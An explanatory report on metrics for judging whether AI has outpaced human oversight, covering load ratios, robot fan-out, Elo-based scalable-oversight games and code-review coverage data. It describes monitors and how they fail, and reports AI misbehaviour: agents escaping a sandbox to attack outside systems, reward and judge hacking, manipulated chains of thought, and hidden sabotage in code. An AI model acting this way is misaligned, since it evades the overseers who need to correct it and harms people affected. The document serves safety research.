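# Measuring whether AI has outpaced human oversight: candidate metrics and the search for a threshold

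## What it means for AI to outpace human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means understanding what AI systems produce or do, and stepping in when something goes wrong. For example, a programmer reads the code a model has written before it goes into a product, a safety team tests a model before release, and a regulator reviews the results. During 2026, laboratory leaders, academics and government officials said, in different words, that AI is outpacing this oversight or soon will be.

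At the end of November, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI may improve faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it if development continues on its current course (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They remained highly uncertain of this, according to a Reuters report on Burnham's appearance before a parliamentary committee, published in The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

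Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed a September paper in a personal capacity, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, they worry that people who withdraw from the research process may lose both the chance to spot problems and the skill to fix them. Dawn Song, a co-author and Meta's vice-president for AI research, argues that human oversight already falls short, and that companies already need AI systems to watch their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who also signed the paper, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL have made a related case. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to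 keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight for "meaningful oversight", but do not expect anyone to understand every line of code or every parameter.

Nobody can yet test these statements. Researchers measure AI capabilities by benchmark scores or by the length of the tasks a model completes, but the ability to oversee AI has no agreed unit, so they cannot directly compare the two. Song says that the shortfall exists now, while AISI's directors say that it could come, and no agreed measurement would show who is right or whether they mean the same shortfall. Two honest people could also look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether its staff have "enough" insight. According to Inc. Russia's (2026) summary of their letter, the directors cannot tell when or by how much AI development will speed up, they name shortages of computing power and fresh training data among the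 things that could slow it, and many of their figures are the developers' own estimates.

### Demand, capacity and the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, offers a usable vocabulary and proposes fourteen metrics. It covers AI R&D automation, the use of AI to carry out parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems, but its definitions are easy to apply to other work.

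Chan and colleagues define *oversight* of a process as the extent to which someone understands it and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing its outputs for errors. Oversight therefore falls short when an engineer can explain a training run but has no power to halt it, or when a manager signs off on an analysis she cannot follow.

*Oversight demand* is how much oversight an activity needs, which depends on how much it produces, how often the product is wrong and what an error would cost. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to oversee: expertise, working hours and tools, whether or not anyone uses them. *Oversight achieved* is what people actually carry out. The quantity of interest is the difference:

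> oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

That subtraction does not include review capacity. A company with fifty qualified reviewers can still have a large gap if it skips review to save money or through negligence, and hiring ten more will not reduce the gap unless they carry out reviews.

Demand for oversight is hard to specify because oversight costs money and can slow research, and people disagree about how much money or speed they would give up for safety. Chan and colleagues avoid this disagreement by looking only at changes in demand, not its absolute level. This is reasonable for a paper about trends, and it lets a company find out whether its oversight gap grew over the past year. But the claim that AI *has* outpaced oversight implies that the gap has passed some size that matters. Anyone who makes that claim has to decide how much oversight is enough, which the paper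 leaves open.

### Why automating AI research could move the gap either way

The most obvious reason to expect a wider gap is that automated researchers work faster than people and produce more experiments, code and decisions each week, any of which may need a check. They may also make more mistakes. The causes Chan and colleagues list are limited ability, training data poisoned by an attacker, and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. Faster progress also raises the stakes, because a decision to develop the next model could bring a bigger jump in capability than it would today.

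Human capacity for oversight may shrink in the meantime. Companies that automate research may employ fewer researchers, which leaves fewer people to review the work. Those who stay write less code and run fewer experiments themselves, so they lose the hands-on knowledge they need to find errors. The results may be harder to follow, for instance if they rest on new mathematics, and people in a hurry get careless. In an extreme case, a handful of people would decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them. Society would then have less oversight even if those people understood the work perfectly.

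Yet the same automation also helps reviewers. It can take over routine coding and leave them more time for checking. AI systems leave logs, activations (the numerical states inside the model) and chains of thought (written-out intermediate reasoning), so an auditor may be able to reconstruct an agent's work in more detail than a human colleague's. Agents can also be monitored continuously, which human staff would not accept. Automated reviewers could be better or cheaper than people at finding faults, and more capable systems may make fewer errors. Chan and colleagues compare the change to the move from assembly, a language close to a machine's own instructions, to higher-level programming languages. Developers stopped writing the low-level instructions themselves and now build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

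The comparison has merit, because nobody considers programmers negligent for not reading the code a compiler produces. But engineers can test a compiler against a specification of what each instruction should do. There is no such specification for an AI system that chooses and interprets an experiment, so it is less clear what would justify trusting it as much.

The other hopeful points depend on conditions that may not hold. Chan and colleagues note that researchers could spend their freed hours building more capable models. That would raise the demand for oversight. The rich record helps only while it is accurate. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring chains of thought, because the reasoning is growing more complex and the models are becoming more capable of manipulating it. His argument appears second-hand in TechRadar's *We can’t control AI if we can’t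 control where it gets its*, an opinion piece by a company founder. Even with a lower error rate, reviewers could face more errors. If a system makes half as many errors per item as a person but produces four times as many items, they face twice as many errors.

### Four senses of "outpace"

People who say that AI is outpacing oversight describe at least four different problems, and fixing one may not help with the others.

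There may be *too much output to review*, even if each item is easy to judge. AISI's directors warn, in Inc. Russia's summary, that AI systems may write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. More reviewers or better tools would help people keep up.

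Or the output may be *too hard to judge*, in which case extra hours do not help much. *AI and the PI*, a viewpoint article on supervising research groups, describes both problems occurring together. A program or plot made with a language model's help arrives quickly and looks polished, but comes with little explanation of why the analysis answers the research question. The supervisor, who remains accountable for the paper, ends up with more to validate and less information to judge it by. The founder writing in TechRadar makes a similar point about approvals: a reviewer who has access to the same web as the AI, but works far more slowly, may end up signing off on work without examining it. The problem is less severe if, as Horvitz and West hold, even partial understanding can be useful. A reviewer who cannot follow a whole proof, for example, may still catch a false step in it.

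Events may also move *too fast to stop*. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report on AI agents, identifies post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as the key practices of oversight. Even a thorough and correct audit can come too late to stop the events it examines. According to The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, agents in a developer's test environment broke out of their sandbox in 2026 and attacked outside systems, and the developer did not detect the attack until another AI company, one of the targets, began tracking it. The article also notes that most governance frameworks assume that a human can observe, evaluate and intervene. In this case, the developer could not intervene because it had not observed the attack.

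Finally, *institutions may be too slow to respond*, even when individual reviewers keep up. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI is still advancing much faster than efforts to manage its risks. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, came out in January 2025. By October the team had published an interim update because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Governments work on even slower schedules. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree on an AI compact at its November 2027 summit, but he has conceded that the world cannot wait that long to act.

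Researchers have to specify which of these problems they are measuring, because one can occur without another. A laboratory could clear its review queue every Friday and still be unable to respond to an incident that unfolds overnight. Song's statement that people already need AI to monitor agents concerns volume and speed. It could be true while Horvitz and West's "enough insight" remains, or false after that insight is lost.

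### The load ratio

Volume is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. The load ratio divides the review hours that the work needs by the review hours that people have:

> load ratio = (items per week × hours per item) ÷ (reviewers × review hours per reviewer per week)

Above 1, careful review of everything is impossible, however conscientious the reviewers are.

Suppose a company has 20 reviewers, each with 10 hours a week for review, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. Together they have 200 hours, enough to review 400 items a week. If the company's AI agents produce 400 items a week, the load ratio is 1. If output rises to 600 items, careful review would take 300 hours and the ratio is 1.5. The company is then 100 hours short each week, and it can handle the shortfall in different ways.

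| Response to 600 items a week | Minutes per reviewed item | Backlog after four weeks | Share of items reviewed so far | Queue ahead of a new item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the standard, let the rest wait | 30 | 800 items | 67% | 2 weeks |
| Shorten every review | 20 | none | 100% | none |
| Keep the standard, release the rest unreviewed | 30 | none | 67% | none |

If reviewers keep spending 30 minutes on each item, the backlog grows by 200 items a week. After four weeks it reaches 800 items, or two full weeks of work. The backlog is visible, and a manager who sees it will ask for more reviewers or fewer items.

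If reviewers instead divide their 200 hours among all 600 items, each item gets 20 minutes. Every item still has a named reviewer and goes out in the week it came in, so no queue forms. A manager who watches only the backlog sees zero, just as when output was 400 items a week, although each item now gets a third less review time. Reviewers who feel responsible for the queue will speed up without being told to, and the errors they miss may not surface for months.

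Time per item would reveal the change, but not whether it did harm. The company may have given its reviewers an AI tool that finds likely faults and explains the code, so that they can do in 20 minutes what used to take 30. In that case the hours needed per item have fallen, the load ratio is back at 1, and nothing has gone wrong. The timesheet would look the same if the shorter reviews were doing harm, so the company has to look at results, above all at escaped defects, the errors that passed review and were found only later. Chan and colleagues propose a metric of this kind, which records for each output whether a human reviewed it, how much AI assisted the review, what defects the output had and when someone found them.

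The arguments about automation each correspond to a term in the formula. Faster agents raise the number of items to review. Unfamiliar or opaque work raises the hours needed per item, while good logs and AI-assisted review lower them. Staff cuts reduce the number of reviewers, while automating routine coding gives the remaining reviewers more hours for review. Whether the gap widens depends on which of these effects are largest.

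According to Inc. Russia, AISI's letter reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs agent work equivalent to nearly six eight-hour days, or 48 hours, every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If checking took five minutes for each hour of agent work, the researcher's daily review would have grown from 20 minutes to about four hours. At ten minutes per hour, it would fill the whole working day, and the load ratio would reach 1 for someone who did nothing but review. Both review times are assumptions and may be too high, since agents presumably make many failed attempts that nobody needs to read. But when output per person grows about twelvefold, review time per unit of output has to fall steeply, or people have to stop checking some of it.

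The ratio also depends on how well "hours per item" reflects the review each item needs. An average of 30 minutes could describe 500 trivial changes and one that needs two weeks. And because the ratio compares demand with capacity, a value below 1 shows only that reviewers have enough time for careful review. At 300 items a week the company's ratio is 0.75, but if its reviewers look at only 100 of them, 200 go unreviewed every week.

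### What a threshold needs

A threshold is a value of a metric, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action. It also requires someone to measure the metric. Under a hypothetical rule for the company above, the company would halve the number of items its agents may submit if an outside auditor, using the review logs, found that the load ratio had stayed above 1 for four weeks running. At 600 items a week, the rule would reduce output to 300 and the ratio from 1.5 to 0.75.

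Public statements seldom contain all of this. The Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026) lists Burnham's four guardrails: human control with the power to step in, openness by developers, oversight by independent experts, and keeping the technology from bad actors. These are principles, and no measurement would show that a company had breached one. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety. The delay would count as the result of a threshold only if someone had set the triggering value beforehand. Without such a value, outsiders cannot predict when the next delay will come or object if it does not.

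Choosing a threshold value requires deciding how much oversight is enough. Careful review of everything is impossible above a load ratio of 1, so 1 seems a natural threshold. But exceeding it is a failure only if everything needs careful review, and a company may have good reason to think that half of its agents' output doesn't need it.

Who should do the measuring is just as contentious. According to Inc. Russia's account of the AISI letter, developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to those limits. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring, openness about automated research, and risk management. Pachocki wants thresholds that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies can enforce. On the question of who must act, The National Law Review points to finance, where regulators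 have for years required firms to name the people who supervise their automated systems. President Trump has dismissed the need for any international guardrails, so in the United States companies may have to act themselves.

Three candidate metrics can be defined precisely enough to measure. The first, *time to audit*, is the time from when an output, action or model comes into existence to when a qualified reviewer reaches a reasoned judgement on it. The second, *review coverage*, is the share of AI outputs or actions that a stated kind of reviewer examines. The kind of reviewer matters because if an automated reviewer reads all 600 items and passes 150 of them to people, coverage is 100% for the automated reviewer and 25% for people. Either figure may be the right one to watch, and the lower one doesn't prove danger if the automated reviewer chooses the 150 well.

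In the example, time to audit would expose the growing queue, and coverage would expose the items released without review. Neither would expose the 20-minute reviews, which score perfectly on both. Chan and colleagues warn of the same weakness, noting that companies may use "human review" to mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit. A threshold on either metric therefore needs a definition of review and some check on review quality, or reviewers can meet it by hurrying.

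*Evaluation lag* applies to whole models. It is the time from a model's first consequential use, including use inside the company, to an adequate evaluation of it. The starting point matters because, according to the letter as reported by Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. If a company finishes evaluating a model after four months of internal use, one week before the public launch, its evaluation lag is four months. Counting from the launch would make the evaluation look a week early.

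## How many machines, and how capable, one person can supervise

Robotics researchers faced a version of the oversight problem two decades ago, when they wanted one person to run several robots at once. They call the number of robots that a person can operate effectively at the same time *fan-out*, and they have measured it with human operators. A newer line of research asks how much more capable an AI system can become before a weaker overseer loses control of it. Both approaches produce numbers, which makes them natural candidates for a threshold, but their assumptions fit AI agents poorly.

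### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from what happens when an operator ignores a robot. It carries on for a while, then drifts off course or meets an obstacle, and its performance falls. *Neglect time* is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. While one robot runs alone, the operator can attend to others, so

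> fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The added 1 is the robot that the operator is dealing with at the moment.

Suppose a coding agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a developer's time. The fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5. In every 25-minute cycle, the developer spends five minutes on each of five agents and returns to the first just as it needs help again. This takes all her time, so her load ratio is 1. It would be 0.6 with three agents and 2 with ten. In Chan and colleagues' terms, fan-out describes oversight capacity rather than oversight achieved.

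A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing the robot down, which does not help finish the job. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run unattended for hours, but writing the instructions could take the operator more time than it saves. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, likewise treat the operator's free time as depending on both the robot's autonomy and the design of its interface.

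### What operators managed in experiments

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots searching a maze. Their first volunteers were paid regardless of how they did, and some barely tried. The researchers then held races for groups of eight people, with cash prizes. Each person had ten targets to find and 18 robots, more than anyone could use. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

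| Type of robot | Fan-out in a dense maze (35% obstacles) | Fan-out in a sparser maze (22% obstacles) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles and tries to get closer | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around obstacles within sensor range | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The people and controls were the same for all three types, so the robots' ability accounts for the difference between the rows. The effort each robot demanded, which Olsen and Wood calculated from the other measurements, did not differ significantly between types. The harder task, a denser maze, also cut the best robots' fan-out by almost half, and a smaller screen that forced people to scroll reduced it further, from 5.1 to 4.0. A fan-out figure therefore holds only for a particular machine, task and set of tools.

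Making robots faster reduced the number one person could supervise. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, which means people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner and needs help sooner. By the same logic, an AI agent that works twice as fast but makes as many mistakes per task will need help twice as often.

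The researchers also had trouble measuring neglect time. They first gave a robot a random starting point and goal, and timed how long it kept going. This overestimated how long people left robots alone in practice, because operators stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead and set short goals when they did not trust the robots with long ones. Olsen and Wood switched to *activity time*, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. If a company uses test-bench timings to calculate how many agents each employee can supervise, it is likely to make the same overestimate.

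### Waiting time

In the basic formula, the operator turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that machines spend waiting:

> fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed that anything is wrong. It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as part of interaction time. If the coding agents in the example wait five minutes on average before the developer gets to them, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3 (20 ÷ (5 + 5) + 1).

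Cummings and Mitchell used a simulated military mission in which each operator supervised four highly automated drones. When they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, enough to cut an estimate of twelve drones to four. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, meaning that operators did not realise a drone needed them. Even when the system handled most decisions and left people to deal with exceptions, capacity was 36% lower than the formula without waiting predicted. More automation may not fix this, because people lose track of what is happening when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded. Cummings and Mitchell offer the corrected formula as an upper limit on how many drones someone can handle, not as a forecast.

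They also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found some support in a computer simulation for the idea that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. For the developer with no waiting time, 70% corresponds to three and a half agents instead of five. If the same holds for people who review AI work, a threshold at a load ratio of 1 would come too late, and 0.7 would be a better first guess. But the 70% figure comes from people controlling vehicles and may not apply unchanged to reading code.

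### From robots to coding agents

Developers who run several AI agents at once are in much the same position as the drone operators. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and most had never run more than five, although one described giving small, isolated problems to 20 cloud sessions. These numbers are closer to those in the maze experiments than to the fleet that one person is sometimes said to direct.

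Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. In a trial with 16 developers, the average peak rose from 2.31 agents to 3.25, and people completed tickets (small, defined coding jobs) 63% faster. They also said they would be comfortable supervising four agents in future, up from 2.56. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The tasks took only about a quarter of an hour, too short for hidden mistakes to cause problems. Better tools can evidently raise the number of agents a person keeps busy, but it is less clear from this trial whether they raise the number a person actually oversees.

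Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as interaction time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of work developers do when using agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Suppose an agent runs for an hour and interrupts its developer once, with a question that takes two minutes to answer. Counting only the interruption gives a fan-out of 60 ÷ 2 + 1 = 31. If the developer also spent eight minutes on instructions and needs 20 minutes to review the result, interaction time is 30 minutes and the fan-out is 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

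The same arithmetic can be applied to the claim in AISI's letter that an average OpenAI researcher directs about 48 hours of agent work a day. If the agents ran only during an eight-hour working day, the researcher would be directing six at once. To oversee six agents properly, the neglect time must be at least five times the interaction time, counting review as interaction. For example, an agent that needs 20 minutes of briefing and review would have to work acceptably on its own for at least 100 minutes. That may well be possible on routine jobs.

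A more serious problem is that someone has to notice when performance falls below an acceptable level, which is when neglect time ends. This was easy in Olsen and Wood's maze, where a robot was either moving or stopped. An AI agent that has misunderstood its task usually keeps producing text and code, and the code may even run. Olsen and Goodrich had already seen a mild form of this problem in robots that moved quickly towards a target but were heading into a dead end.

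Suppose the coding agent goes wrong after 20 minutes, but the developer doesn't notice until an hour after it started, and then spends five minutes fixing it. Someone who reads the log and takes the whole hour for good work will calculate a fan-out of 60 ÷ 5 + 1 = 13. Someone who knows when the trouble began will count 20 minutes of neglect time and 40 minutes of waiting, and get 20 ÷ (5 + 40) + 1, or about 1.4. The first calculation would justify giving the developer more agents when she could barely supervise one, and it would produce an even higher figure for a less attentive developer.

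Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even among those who saw explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code. Reading the code carefully is difficult because coding agents write roughly six to nine times faster than an average adult reads. A developer who tried to read every word of one agent's output as it appeared would fall behind immediately and have no attention left for a second agent.

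Fan-out is still useful where a supervisor can tell right away that a machine has failed. An agent whose work must pass a thorough set of automatic tests is like the robot that stops at an obstacle, and a company could set limits for that kind of work with some confidence. For open-ended research or design, the company would first have to find out how quickly its supervisors notice failures.

### When the overseer is less capable

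A supervisor with only one agent and plenty of time may still be unable to judge its work. Researchers study this problem as part of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems reliably when human attention is limited or the systems outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the first condition to Amodei and colleagues (2016), who wanted to make good use of limited human oversight during training, and the second to Bowman and colleagues (2022), who considered systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

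Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use the term more narrowly, to mean weaker AI systems monitoring stronger ones. To study how the chance that oversight succeeds changes as the gap in ability grows, they had language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They then gave the players Elo ratings, as in chess.

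An Elo rating turns wins and losses into a number. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

> overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24% of games, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%.

Each model received two ratings in every game, one for playing overseer and one for playing the opponent, because a model may be better at hiding things than at finding them. Engels and colleagues then compared these with a rating of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once more ability no longer helps, as happens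 in noughts and crosses. The slope of the middle part is how much a player's game rating rises with each extra point of general ability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group and vote them out | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
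| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, opponents barely change | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap is in general ability, so the percentages depend on how general ability translates into skill at each game and do not follow directly from the chess formula. Debate's percentage is much higher than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly reports that, across the wider literature, stronger debaters raise the accuracy of AI judges only modestly.

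In Backdoor Code, opponents gain more from extra ability than overseers do, which makes it seem the most worrying of the games. When Engels and colleagues examined the programs, they found that stronger models produced working faults more often but were no better at disguising them. The faults were also simpler than real attacks, and often obvious to a human reader.

The figures in the last column are for a 400-point gap, but the general ratings of the models in the study ran only from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. The figures therefore extend the fitted lines beyond the data. If the lines bend there, the estimates are too high or too low.

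### Overseeing in steps

The success rates in the table already assume that a weak system oversees a much stronger one through intermediate systems rather than directly. A developer could use the weak system to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each step and look for the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance.

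Suppose a game favours overseers by 400 points when both sides have equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. If the target is a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, overseeing it in a single step cancels the overseer's advantage and leaves a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer at each step keeps a 200-point advantage and wins about 76% of the time, so the chance that both steps succeed is about 58%. With three steps, the overall chance falls to about 56%, because the chance of winning each step rises too little to offset the extra step.

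Small steps help up to a point if the game favours the overseer. If it favours the opponent, a single step is generally best by this calculation, because each additional step is another chance for the overseer to lose. Engels and colleagues conclude that oversight tasks should give the overseer a head start and reward extra ability in the overseer more than in the opponent.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, though the paper acknowledges that in practice they may not be. A model that gets past its overseer becomes the overseer in the next round. If it has a hidden fault, it may approve a successor with the same fault, and the developer would have no reason to distrust either.

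The risk of losing control also depends on how often a developer repeats the process. Engels and colleagues calculate a half-life for control, assuming that any single failure would be permanent. At a 10% risk of failure per round, the chance of still being in control falls to half after six to seven rounds. That takes a little over two years with a round every four months, but only about 13 months with one every two months. Faster AI research could therefore shorten the safe period even if oversight were no worse in any given round. None of the four games comes close to meeting the American limit for nuclear reactors that the paper cites for comparison, which is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to the core.

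### What later tests found

Several papers from 2026 test the idea that success depends on the ability gap, using new settings instead of rerunning the four games. *FormalJudge* (2026) comes closest to confirming it. In 16 pairings, models of four sizes tried to detect deception in records of work by agents of the same four sizes. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. But when the judges used formal verification, which checks a record against explicit logical conditions, accuracy stayed above 90% for every size of agent. Even the smallest judge did well against the largest agent. A good tool can apparently make up for a large difference in ability, at least where someone can write down precisely what counts as a violation.

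Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, is more sceptical about the gap. Wang trained small language models on school maths problems and rewarded them when another model, the judge, accepted their answers as correct. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers to fresh problems fell from 33% to 25%.

In two comparisons that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the bigger ability advantage over the model in training was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. How badly training fooled a judge depended more closely on how well that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start than on the ability gap. Judges of about the same size from different developers also varied widely. But there were only 12 pairings, too few to separate the two explanations formally, and in nearly all of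 them the judge was at least as strong as the model it judged. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on the gap alone than evidence about a weak overseer facing a strong system.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no detectable link between the capability of nine AI monitors and how far they fell short of the best possible result, although a sample of nine could reveal only a strong link. This result and Wang's suggest that a general ability rating is a poor basis for a threshold. Two overseers with the same rating may differ a lot in how well they oversee, but a regulator who set a maximum permitted gap in ratings would treat them alike. Testing each overseer on the job it has to do would be safer.

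*Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that the relationships measured by Engels and colleagues need a theory of how to allocate oversight, because even an accurate curve would not show a company where to use its best overseers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a protocol with formal guarantees for overseeing agents in use.

### From games to real work

The overseers in all four games were AI systems, so the success rates don't directly measure how well people would do. A programmer has no Chatbot Arena rating, and may beat a model at spotting a suspicious change in a familiar system while losing to it at almost everything else. The opponents were also instructed to deceive. Most of the work an AI agent does for a company is not adversarial, and ordinary mistakes may be easier to find than deliberately hidden faults. But real software spans many files, and real attacks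 can be subtler than the ones in the game. It is hard to say whether success rates at work would be higher or lower than 10%.

There is also little practical experience. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on scaling *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output. The robotics experiments tested people supervising different numbers of machines, but those machines were less capable than their operators. Engels and colleagues studied differences in ability without using human supervisors.

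The limits on how many agents one person can supervise and how capable those agents can be probably interact. As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes, so they can run longer without intervention and one person can supervise more of them. The remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, which would also make interventions less frequent. A company that tracked only how often its developers intervened could not tell whether the agents were making fewer mistakes or the developers were missing more of them, and might assign each developer more agents in either case.

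A company could separate waiting time from neglect time by planting known faults in agents' work and timing how long supervisors take to notice. Because the company would know when each fault began, it could count the delay as waiting time instead of mistaking it for neglect time. Repeating the exercise with each new model would show whether people became worse at oversight as the models improved, which is roughly what the Elo curves show for AI overseers. The faults would have to resemble the mistakes the new model makes, and those are hard to collect if supervisors are already missing them.

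## Code review when AI writes most of the code

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code. In a code review, someone other than the author reads the change, may comment on it, and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. Software platforms record who opened and reviewed each pull request, what they wrote, and when. Researchers can therefore compare human review before and after AI agents arrived without planting faults or running an experiment. The records show that someone approved a change, but not how carefully they read it.

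### Coverage and depth in open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, mainly proposes a way to test whether people understand the work they approve. It also examines the public review records of 224 organisations that develop AI, which cover between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. The paper compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. It counts only activity within eight weeks of a pull request's creation, so that the newest pull requests had as much time to attract reviews as the oldest.

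A pull request counted as AI-written if a coding tool had left a trace. The trace could be a signature in the record of changes, an author account belonging to an agent, or a branch name (the label of the working copy) that began with a tool's usual prefix. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The true share of AI-written pull requests is higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and some projects erase the signatures when they merge. The group without detected AI use therefore includes an unknown amount of AI-written code, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

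Bodkin and colleagues treated 42 high-volume accounts separately. Each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters.

| Type of pull request | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | (none detected) | 71% | (none detected) | 1.44 |
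| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

The review rate for work without detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout. The rate for AI-written work was lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting projects by their number of core contributors removes the gap. In June 2026 the weighted rates were 78.1% for AI-written work and 78.2% for the rest. The unweighted gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge a lot of AI-written code for their size and review less of it. The unweighted rate better shows how much unreviewed code gets merged, while the weighted rate is closer to what a typical contributor experiences.

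The high-volume accounts produced 4.7% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Nobody checked whether these accounts used AI, and some may run ordinary scripts that make routine updates. When the monthly counts for all three groups are combined, human review coverage fell from about 76% to about 68%. But in the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, it rose from about 76% to 78%. By this measure, established projects kept up with review, and the overall decline came from projects that were new or had been less active.

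The rate of review comments fell almost everywhere. For work without detected AI use, comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early 2024 level. For AI-written work, they fell to 36% of that same baseline. Coverage can evidently hold steady while the depth of review falls, as it did for the imaginary company whose reviewers divided 200 hours among 600 items. The established projects would have met a rule requiring human review of 75% of pull requests.

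### What fewer comments per line can mean

Longer pull requests explain most of the fall in comments per thousand lines. According to the paper's monthly totals, a reviewed pull request averaged 366 lines and 1.45 comments in early 2024. In June 2026, the averages were 603 lines and 1.10 comments for pull requests without detected AI use, and 772 lines and 1.11 comments for those with it. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per pull request, but even if they had written as many as before, the rate per thousand lines would have fallen from 3.96 to 2.4 without detected AI use and to 1.9 with it.

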